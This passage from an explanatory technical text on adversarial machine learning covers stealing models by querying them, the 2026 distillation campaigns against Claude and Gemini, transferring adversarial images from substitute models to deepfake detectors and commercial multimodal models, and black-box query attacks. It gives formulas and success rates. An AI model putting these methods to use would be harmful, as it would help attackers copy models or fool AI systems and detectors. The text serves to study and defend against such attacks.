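If the set doubled every round, ten rounds would take 102,400 queries. Papernot and colleagues therefore let it double for the first few rounds, then extended only a fixed number of randomly chosen points per round. With three doubling rounds and 400 points in each of the next seven, the total is 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries. They also reversed the direction of the step every few rounds, because steps that always go the same way eventually push pixel values out of the valid range.

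The researchers trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's services, then attacked them using logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, as the substitute. With 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%. With 2,000 queries and both refinements, Google's rate rose to 97.72%. These were all small models trained for an easy task, and the services are a decade old. By comparison, the later campaigns against language models run to many millions of queries.

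A substitute's gradients can be more useful than the target's own. Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke with a better objective, flattens the gradients near ordinary inputs. In Papernot and colleagues' tests, it stopped FGSM attacks computed directly on the defended model but not those computed on a substitute, which had learned roughly the same boundaries without the flattening. Training the target on adversarial examples with the full budget of 0.3 worked much better, cutting the success rate of attacks from the substitute to 1.31%.

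### Solving for the parameters

When a service returns probabilities as well as labels, an attacker may be able to calculate the model's parameters instead of training an imitation. Three messages were enough to recover the toy spam filter's two weights because the filter returned its raw score. Real services more often return a probability, which takes one extra step to convert back to a raw score.

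A logistic model with two features, a and b, might compute a score s = 2a − b + 0.5 and turn it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The attacker sees only p. But the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal s, so each answer gives one linear equation in three unknowns: the two weights and the constant, or bias.

| Query (a, b) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
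| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives the bias, 0.5. Subtracting the bias from the second row gives the first weight, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, and subtracting it from the third row gives the second weight, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. Three queries therefore recover the whole model, and a model with d features takes d + 1, as Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

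Rounding the probabilities offers little protection. If the service returned 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would get weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, and a few more queries would improve the estimate. Returning only labels protects the model better. The three queries above would then return "yes", "yes" and "no", and the attacker would have to search for the line where the answer flips. Even a perfect search could not recover the scale of the weights and bias, because weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 give the same label as the real model for every input. This hardly matters to an attacker who wants to evade the model, since the line is in the same place.

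Amazon's digit classifier was probably a logistic model too, judging by the service's documentation. The service also returned probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues deliberately ignored. If Amazon fed the 784 pixel values to the model unchanged, equation solving with those probabilities could in principle have produced a nearly exact copy from 785 queries, about as many as the 800 they used.

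The parameters of a neural network are harder to recover because its hidden layers put many bends in the function from input to output, so an attacker can't write one set of linear equations that holds for every input. Researchers have recovered the parameters of small networks by locating the bends one by one, but for large models attackers generally have to train an imitation.

### Copying the skill or copying the mistakes

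Matthew Jagielski and colleagues (2020), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguished two standards for a copy: accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, and fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong.

Someone preparing an attack usually wants a copy with high fidelity, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the target, including the errors the attacker is trying to predict. Suppose a target gets 90 of 100 inputs right. A copy that gets all 100 right is more accurate but agrees with the target on only 90, while a copy that repeats all ten errors is 90% accurate and has perfect fidelity. The more accurate copy would suit someone who wants a competing product. Fidelity matters most for verification, where the attacker tests an input on the copy and relies on the target reacting the same way.

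In one experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a neural-network substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 78.01% of test images after nine rounds. Reversing the step direction raised agreement to 89.28%. Agreement with a decision-tree target stayed near 60%, perhaps because a tree's output changes in jumps.

Overall fidelity is still only a rough guide to how useful a substitute is for crafting adversarial inputs. FGSM requires the substitute's slopes to point in roughly the right direction near the inputs under attack. Agreement on ordinary test images doesn't measure that directly, and the traffic-sign result shows that accuracy doesn't either.

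### What production language models gave away

A modern language model has far too many parameters for an outsider to solve for them all, but queries can reveal some of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20 in query fees. They also worked out the internal width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had not published.

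The method works because a language model summarises its input in a hidden list of numbers much shorter than its vocabulary, which the last layer expands into a score for every token. If the hidden list had two numbers and the vocabulary five tokens, every set of five scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. Someone who collected many sets of scores would find that they vary in only two independent ways, and so learn the width of the hidden list. Real models have a few thousand hidden numbers and a far larger vocabulary, but the algebra is the same.

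After the researchers notified them, OpenAI and Google restricted the interface options that had let outsiders reconstruct full sets of scores. A model's last layer is of limited help to an attacker anyway, because token-swapping attacks such as GCG need gradients through the whole model, so the attacker would still need a substitute for all the earlier layers.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

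Distillation campaigns are by far the largest known efforts to copy models by querying them. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company uses a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google did not say who was responsible, but attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. That month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek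 had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February. It reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models, with over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large pools of accounts and replace each one that gets banned. MITRE added these resellers to ATLAS in March as "AI Service Proxies" and rates the technique "Realized", its label for methods that real attackers have used.

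The numbers then grew quickly. In a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare describes, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
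| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so ranking the labs by them is misleading. Per day, Alibaba's count is only about twice DeepSeek's. Alibaba's total also covers some of the same period as the 28.8 million in the letter, so the two can't be added. And an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, and that Zhipu used most of its traffic during one ten-day period to clean up outputs it had already collected. The other two labs aren't in the table. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up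 its own reseller behind a shell company.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records. It also competes with the labs it accuses, and its February post uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

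The US government has made similar accusations. The White House did so in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six companies, StepFun and five that are also on Anthropic's lists. The three agencies' joint advisory (2026) goes further than Anthropic and calls distillation the core of these companies' model development. However, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and both came out in August 2025 or later. Several companies support the broader accusation, but the error in the dates is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

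The campaigns have continued. In early December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cited people with direct knowledge who said that many Chinese developers had turned to Gemini because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had become harder to distill.

### Capability or attack preparation?

These campaigns used the technique ATLAS calls replication, but the evidence suggests that their aim was product development rather than attack staging. The prompts concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which are capabilities a developer would want in a product. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its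 traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The labs also handled their data as if they wanted accuracy rather than fidelity. Zhipu scored and filtered its training data, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. An attacker who wanted fidelity would keep the teacher's bad answers, since those show where it fails. No published account describes a lab using a distilled model to craft inputs against its teacher. Zhipu did seek computer security skills, but these are a general capability, and having a model with them is different from preparing an attack on Claude.

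The campaigns included some attack staging, with extraction as the attack. Anthropic describes one lab that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. In ATLAS terms, the trial requests were verification and the larger campaign was exfiltration.

Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that extraction typically poses no risk to ordinary users, because it doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the service. That would no longer hold if someone used the copy to prepare inputs that mislead the original. The attacker need not have made the copy, since several of the accused labs publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download a student of Claude or GPT and compute gradients on it. These accounts don't establish whether such a student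 makes a better substitute than an unrelated model of the same size. Its training may have brought its answers closer to the teacher's, but Anthropic says that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over, so the two could differ most on the requests that an attacker cares about.

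## When inputs made on a substitute fool the target

An input made on a substitute helps an attacker only if it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. In published tests, transfer rates range from under 10% to over 80%, depending on how closely the two models are related, how the attacker made the input and what the researchers counted as success.

### How far a borrowed gradient goes

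Let g_s be the gradient of the substitute's loss with respect to the input, and g_t the target's. A small change δ raises the target's loss by roughly δ · g_t, which means multiplying each pixel's change by the target's slope for that pixel and adding up the results. The attacker can't compute g_t and has to follow g_s instead. If the budget ε limits the straight-line distance (L2), the attacker sets δ = ε × g_s / ‖g_s‖, and then

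rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g_t‖ × cos(g_s, g_t).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker with white-box access follows g_t itself, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε × ‖g_t‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this rise that an input made on the substitute produces in the target, so a cosine of 0.2 gives a fifth of the white-box rise.

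A fifth of the white-box effect can be enough, because an undefended model often gets the answer wrong long before a white-box attack has used its whole budget. If the correct label leads by 1.5 points and a white-box attack could cut that lead by 10, an attack with a fifth of the effect would cut it by 2, which still changes the answer. A cosine of 0.2 is also far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

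Under the more common L∞ limit, the attacker uses only the sign of each slope. If all the target's slopes are the same size and the two models agree on the sign for 60% of pixels, 60% of the changes help the attack and 40% work against it, so the net effect is again a fifth of the white-box effect.

The formula also contains ‖g_t‖, the size of the target's gradient, which depends only on the target. A target with large gradients is easier to fool from any substitute. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both gradient alignment and the size of the target's gradient as factors, and links the second to the target's complexity. A more complex model has more freedom to fit its training data, so between training examples a small change to the input can move its output further.

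### Why two models' gradients agree

The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar gradients. In one geometric account, the adversarial inputs near a photograph fill a region with many dimensions, and if two models' regions overlap, any input in the overlap fools both. According to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, earlier researchers observed that different models may learn boundaries that intersect in adversarial directions as well as ordinary ones, and that adversarial examples transfer better when they do.

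Another explanation lies in the training data. Some patterns in the data help predict the label, but a tiny change can erase or reverse them. Researchers call these non-robust features. For example, a program that generates fake faces may leave faint traces in the pixels. Two detectors trained on its output may both rely on those traces, even if their designs are different. An attacker who erases the traces would then fool both detectors.

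The two accounts are compatible, since models that rely on the same fragile patterns will have overlapping regions and similar gradients. But if the account based on features is right, transfer should be more common between models that share training data, which researchers can test without measuring gradients.

### Overfitting the substitute

Making an attack stronger against the substitute can make it weaker against the target. In the ResNet-50 test described earlier, ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 about twice as often as FGSM's single step, but the resulting images fooled most other models less often. Over many steps, the attack increasingly exploits quirks of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Attackers have several ways to limit this, and nearly all involve averaging.

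Momentum averages over steps. The attacker keeps a running total m and moves along its sign:

m ← μ × m + g / ‖g‖₁, then x′ ← Π( x′ + α × sign(m) ).

Here g is the current gradient, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, μ (mu) sets how much of the old total to keep, and α and Π are the step size and projection from PGD. With μ = 1, a pixel whose scaled slope is +1 at three successive steps reaches a total of 3, while one that goes +1, −1, +1 ends at 1. The total therefore favors directions that persist across steps over those that depend on the search's exact position. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses a variant that also averages each gradient over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness. This variant takes about seven times as long as a 20-step PGD attack.

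Input transformation methods average gradients over altered copies of the image. This resembles expectation over transformation, but the variation stands in for an unknown model rather than an unknown camera angle. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which accept images as well as text. At each step they made five copies of the image at brightness levels from a quarter to four times the original, shifted the colours of each at random and averaged the gradients. On a sample of 100 image pairs, the full attack succeeded 85.5% of the time across six commercial models, compared with 67.5% without the altered copies.

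An ensemble averages over several substitutes. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the gain. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all models and a private part at right angles to everything else. If any two models' gradients have a cosine of c, the average of k substitutes has a cosine with the target of

c / √( c + (1 − c)/k ).

For c = 0.2, one substitute gives a value of 0.2 and five give 0.33. Adding more substitutes can't raise the value above 0.45, because the target also has a part that the substitutes don't share.

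The choice of substitutes matters as well as their number, because some models are more closely related than others. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, took an existing attack that used three versions of the same kind of image model and added two models of other kinds. The attack's average success rate on six open multimodal models rose from 56.3% to 68.1%. The largest gain, 23 points, was on InternVL3-78B, and one of the two added models came from a smaller InternVL3 model. This suggests that substitutes work better against targets from the same family, although a model from the next InternVL generation gained only 7.5 points.

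AutoAttack ignores these considerations, and its inputs transfer less well than those from Admix, an attack that mixes faint copies of other pictures into the input while computing gradients. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on substitutes and tried the results on other models. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, undefended classifiers of everyday photographs misclassified 24.2% of images without an attack, 51.2% with AutoAttack and 71.1% with Admix.

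### Sixty detectors attacking each other

Most transfer studies use a handful of models that differ in several ways at once, so they can't isolate what makes two models compatible. To separate the causes, Mamede and colleagues built 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of fakes. Four sets each contained one kind of manipulation: face swapping, re-enactment of expressions, wholly synthetic faces or face editing. The fifth combined all four.

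The attacker aimed to make a detector accept a fake as real. The researchers altered 2,000 fake images on each of 60 detectors with a budget of 8/255, using AutoAttack and then the Carlini–Wagner attack with expectation over transformation. They tried every altered image on the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs of substitute and target for each attack. They counted only fakes that the target had caught before the alteration.

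AutoAttack and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack both succeeded more than 99.7% of the time on the substitute detector used to make the images. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and the Carlini–Wagner version 19.52%. The Carlini–Wagner version averaged over transformed copies of each image and had to push the substitute's score past its threshold by a set margin. Either feature could explain why it succeeded more often on other detectors.

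Mamede and colleagues tested what compatibility depends on by comparing pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table gives the difference in success rate, in percentage points.

| Shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | +22.34 | +13.48 |
| Pretraining | +9.39 | +21.25 |
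| Set of fakes used in training | +3.19 | +19.03 |
| Broad family only (convolutional network or transformer) | +3.73 | +7.12 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. Shared data and pretraining had large effects under the second attack, as the account based on non-robust features predicts, though Mamede and colleagues did not measure features or gradients directly. AutoAttack depended much more on network design, perhaps because it exploits finer details of how a particular design responds to input. The relationship between the models mattered more than the quality of the substitute. No family, pretraining method or training set was consistently better as a source of attacks than as a target.

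The pretraining result is the most useful to an attacker. Developers often start from a public pretrained model and adjust it for their own task, which apparently leaves many of the original weaknesses in place. An attacker who correctly guesses which model the developer started from can build a substitute whose adversarial inputs are more likely to fool the target, without seeing the developer's private data. A model distilled from Claude may not share Claude's pretraining, so the finding doesn't show that it would make a good substitute for Claude.

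The averages of 7% and 20% make transfer look like a minor threat to these detectors because they describe an attacker who picks one substitute blindly. Mamede and colleagues also calculated how often at least one of the available altered versions of an image fooled the target. With all 59 other detectors as substitutes and both attacks, the rate was 96.37%. They then excluded every substitute that had the target's network design or whose training data included the target's full set of fakes. With the 30 or 40 substitutes left for each target, the rate was still 64.48%.

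This calculation, which the researchers call an oracle, gives an upper limit because it assumes the attacker knows which of the 60 or more versions of each image will work. Finding out would normally mean testing candidates on the target. Given a random fake and a random real image from the full mix of manipulations, the detectors also scored the fake as more suspicious only 75.3% of the time on average. A detector that catches many fakes by a narrow margin is easier to fool. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much chance variation in training affects transfer.

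### Commercial models that read images

Transfer to commercial multimodal models is harder in one way, because researchers usually try to make the model report something specific rather than just make a mistake. But open substitutes for part of the model make it easier. These models generally use an image encoder to turn a picture into embeddings for the language model, and although companies don't publish their commercial encoders, anyone can download open ones that do the same job.

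The attacker chooses a picture p that the model should "see" and alters the original x until the encoders give the two similar embeddings. If e(·) is an encoder's embedding of a picture, the basic problem is

minimise 1 − cos( e(x + δ), e(p) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

averaged over the substitutes. No text is involved, and the attacker doesn't need to know what question the user will ask. Jia and colleagues also compared the two pictures piece by piece. They grouped the embeddings of small patches into ten clusters per picture and matched similar clusters to each other. Without this local matching, success on their 100-pair sample fell from 85.5% to 69.2%.

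The attack used five open encoders, 300 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. In August 2026, the resulting images were tested on five commercial models, with 1,000 image pairs for each. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, and no queries were sent to the target models while the images were being made.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 55.7% |
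| GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The same attack averaged 75.0% on six earlier commercial models. But Jia and colleagues chose several of its settings by comparing results on those six, so the August figure is the fairer measure of how it does on an unfamiliar target. The rates also depend heavily on the attack. The strongest rival method averaged 45.2% on the same five models.

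An attack succeeds if GPT-4o gives a score of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the similarity between the target's description of the altered picture and its description of p, written in at most 25 words. GPT-4o is instructed to ignore fine details and to treat scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as meaning the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. An altered picture can therefore pass even if the target's description of it matches p only loosely. Pictures seldom pass by accident, though, since the weakest attack in the comparison scored only 0.1% on the six earlier models.

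Wang and colleagues used the same kind of test and the same budget in a May 2026 paper, and they report their attack's success at stricter thresholds in an appendix.

| Similarity threshold | Average over six commercial models | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.1% | 92.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.6 | 57.0% | 81.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.7 | 47.9% | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.8 | 30.5% | 54.3% | 17.7% |
| 0.9 | 9.6% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

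The attack thus conveys the subject about three quarters of the time, produces a closely related description less than a third of the time, and produces a nearly identical one about a tenth of the time. Some of the drop at 0.9 may come from the test itself, because two descriptions of the same picture can differ enough in wording to score below that threshold. The lower rates don't matter to an attacker who wants a photograph of a street filed under "dogs", which requires only the subject, but an attacker who wants the model to report a particular scene will usually fail. Wang and colleagues also found that their attack was less effective when p consisted of dense text and the original picture had strong, contrasting patterns.

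Making each image took 109.32 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, an attacker could prepare 1,000 images offline in about 30 hours on one chip. The changes are visible, however. The altered images averaged 0.73 against the originals on a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1.

Many of these adversarial images also still work after routine processing. In Jia and colleagues' 100-pair sample, JPEG compression at a common quality setting lowered the attack's success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a neural network designed to remove adversarial changes from images lowered it to 58.7%. Compression had a larger effect on Wang and colleagues' attack, whose success rate fell from 88.6% to 70.1% on four open models.

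These rates can't be compared directly with those for deepfake detectors, because the multimodal attacks had twice the budget and optimised each image on five encoders together, while Mamede and colleagues used one substitute at a time. The criteria for success also differ. The image results don't carry over to text, where token sequences optimised on one language model have transferred less reliably to others.

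### Do robust models make better substitutes?

Developers can harden a model by training it on adversarial examples. Two recent studies disagree about whether a hardened model makes a better substitute.

Awad and colleagues trained hardened versions of 36 network designs. They made adversarial examples on ordinary and hardened versions of four small designs, then tested the examples on ordinary and hardened versions of eight larger ones. Fenaux and colleagues collected 181 existing models and averaged their results over nine attacks. The table gives the targets' remaining accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so a lower figure means better transfer. The hardened substitute shown for Fenaux and colleagues is the one that ranked in the middle for robustness.

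| Substitute | Target | Awad and colleagues, budget 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 32.9% | 42.6% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 26.6% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 48.1% | 70.0% |
| Hardened | Hardened | 13.2% | 67.4% |

Both studies found that a hardened substitute works better against hardened targets, by 35 points in one study and less than three in the other. Against ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found hardened substitutes slightly better, but Fenaux and colleagues found them far worse, with the targets keeping most of the 75.8% accuracy they had without an attack.

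Awad and colleagues attribute their result to what the models learn. They mapped which pixels most influenced two versions of one network as it classified a picture of an ostrich. The hardened version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that any model that recognises ostriches has to use their general shape, so an attack on the shape should transfer widely. The explanation is plausible, but a few such maps are weak evidence for it.

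Different perturbation budgets probably explain much of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues hardened their models against changes of only 2/255, then attacked with 16/255. A 20-step PGD attack at 5/255 already reduced all of these models to at most 13% accuracy, so at 16/255 the substitutes were easy to fool and the attack could alter features as large as a head or a leg. Fenaux and colleagues took most of their hardened models from a public ranking that tests ImageNet models at 4/255, and attacked them at that same budget. Within that limit, an attacker can barely change the general shapes that a hardened substitute relies on, and the substitute's gradients contain little information about the fragile textures that would fool an ordinary target. Neither study tested this explanation by running the same models at both budgets.

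Results from one of the nine attacks indirectly support this. The attack keeps training the substitute at a high learning rate before using it, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect undoes the hardening. Starting from the same hardened substitute, this attack cut ordinary targets' accuracy to 45.0%, while none of the other eight cut it below 65%.

The better choice of substitute can also change when its design is related to the target's. In Awad and colleagues' tests on ordinary targets, the ordinary substitute did better than the hardened one when a small DenseNet stood in for a larger one, EfficientNet-B0 for EfficientNet-B7, and a small vision transformer for a larger one. But the hardened substitute did better when MobileNetV2 stood in for the newer MobileNetV3. A hardened substitute seems most useful to an attacker who has a large budget and doesn't know the target's design, or who expects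 the target to be hardened too.

The last case matters for judging defences because, as Fenaux and colleagues point out, most evaluations of transfer use only ordinary substitutes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best attack from an ordinary substitute raised hardened targets' error rate by 4.6 points, while the best from a hardened substitute raised it by 17.2. Papernot and colleagues cut an attack's success to 1.31% by hardening the target, but the attack came from an ordinary substitute, so the defence may be weaker than that figure suggests.

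## Querying the target to refine and test an attack

An attacker who can send inputs to the target and see its answers can use those answers to search for an adversarial example or to check whether a finished one works, and so doesn't have to rely on transfer. A check may take a single query, while a search takes anywhere from one to millions, depending mainly on how much information the target returns and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer.

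### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure the slope for one input at a time, as with the toy spam filter, but an image has far more inputs. For a 299 by 299 pixel colour image, measuring every slope from both sides takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient after each step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. They drew a random direction u and queried the target a small distance σ (sigma) to either side of the image:

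estimated gradient = 1/(2nσ) × sum over n pairs of [ P(x + σu) − P(x − σu) ] × u.

P is the probability of the label the attacker wants. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the formula weights that direction by its slope. The toy filter's score of 3a − 2b gives a small example, starting from the point (2, 1) with σ = 0.1:

| Direction u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Slope along u | Slope × u |
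|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 | (5, −5) |

The average of the last column is (3, −2), the true gradient. The estimate is exact because there are as many pairs as inputs and the two directions are at right angles.

The estimate is much rougher for images. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, to estimate each gradient for an image with 268,203 pixel values. An estimate from 25 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. But the cosine is nearly always positive, and the errors partly cancel over many steps because they differ between estimates. If the true gradient stayed the same throughout, 231 such estimates combined would have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

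Ilyas and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) with estimated gradients and a perturbation budget of 0.05 to make an image classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries per image, or 231 gradient estimates.

When the target returned a score for its top label only, the attack started from a photograph that already had the wanted label and gradually blended in the original image, keeping the wanted label on top. This took a median of 49,624 queries. The same method made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%, though with twice the perturbation budget.

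### Random search

An attacker with access to scores can also use random search, which doesn't need slopes. The attacker makes a random change and keeps it only if the score moves the right way. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which AutoAttack includes, made this efficient by choosing the changes well. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. It then picks squares at random places and shifts each colour inside them up or down by the full budget. On a 224 by 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and they shrink as the search goes on.

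Square changes work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters across the image. A change affects a filter most when it covers the filter's whole patch. If the attacker can alter 36 pixels and the filters are 3 by 3, a 6 by 6 square fully covers 16 filter positions, a 3 by 12 rectangle covers 10, and a 2 by 18 strip covers none. On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

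With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for one network and on none for two others. The averages for the three networks were 197, 73 and 31 queries, and the medians were 24, 11 and 1. A median of 1 means that the stripes alone made the network misclassify at least half the images. The averages are higher because a few difficult images took most of the queries, so an attacker who can choose among several images would need fewer queries. Any wrong answer also counted as a success in these attacks, and that is much easier to get than a chosen answer.

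Black-box search can beat white-box methods when a model's gradients are misleading. On one hardened digit classifier, white-box PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Walking along the boundary

Many services return only a label. A small change to an ordinary photograph usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns almost nothing. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) attributes this difficulty to labels flipping only near the decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different labels. Decision-based attacks, which use only labels, therefore start by finding an input near the boundary.

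Boundary Attack (2018) starts from an image that the target already gets wrong. At each step the attacker tries a random move that brings the image closer to the original, and keeps it only if the target's answer is still wrong. The image gradually moves towards the original along the boundary between wrong and correct answers. The method doesn't use the discarded moves, although each one shows a point where the target answers correctly.

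Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used that discarded information. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The attacker takes the line between the current wrong image and the original and finds the boundary by repeated halving. Ten queries locate it to about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. From there, the attacker tries small moves in many random directions u, recording r = +1 if the answer is wrong and r = −1 if it is right. The average of r × u estimates the direction that leads deepest into the wrong answer.
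3. The attacker takes a larger step that way, halving it if necessary until the answer is wrong. The next line back to the original then usually crosses the boundary at a closer point.

In the toy filter, four labels are enough to estimate the best direction in which to change a message. A message at (2, 3) scores exactly zero, so it lies on the boundary. Adding a link or removing a familiar word gets it blocked, which counts as −1. Removing a link or adding a familiar word gets it through, which counts as +1. Multiplying each change by its label and averaging the four results gives (−0.5, 0.5), which is about 11 degrees from the best direction, (−3, 2).

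Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table shows each attack's median distance, converted to the typical change per pixel value on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong answer | HopSkipJump, any wrong answer | Boundary Attack, chosen answer | HopSkipJump, chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.2 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 47.3 |
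| 5,000 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 54.5 | 25.5 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 26.9 | 7.2 |

### How few queries are enough

Newer methods need far fewer queries. Under the L∞ limit, a successful change usually moves nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so the attacker mainly has to find the right sign for each one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a pattern of signs based on the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, without using any queries, and then flips groups of neighbouring pixels together. The table gives the method's success rates with a perturbation budget of 0.05, alongside those of ADBA, the strongest earlier method in the paper's comparison. CLIP is a type of model that matches images with text.

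| Query limit | New method, ResNet-50 | ADBA, ResNet-50 | New method, CLIP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 78.5% |

The new method typically took 10 to 20 queries on image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, though this count excludes failed attacks.

Liu and colleagues also report a success rate of 20.5% for HopSkipJump with 500 queries and 21.0% with 5,000. The 21.0% figure is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' own test on a ResNet-50. After 5,000 queries, half the images in that test needed a change of 0.017 or less, well within the budget of 0.05. The comparison with ADBA is therefore a better guide to how much the new method adds.

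The next table lists these results with the earlier ones. All the attacks used ImageNet classifiers and a budget of 0.05, but the networks and images differed. The costs assume $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price Ilyas and colleagues give for one commercial service in 2018.

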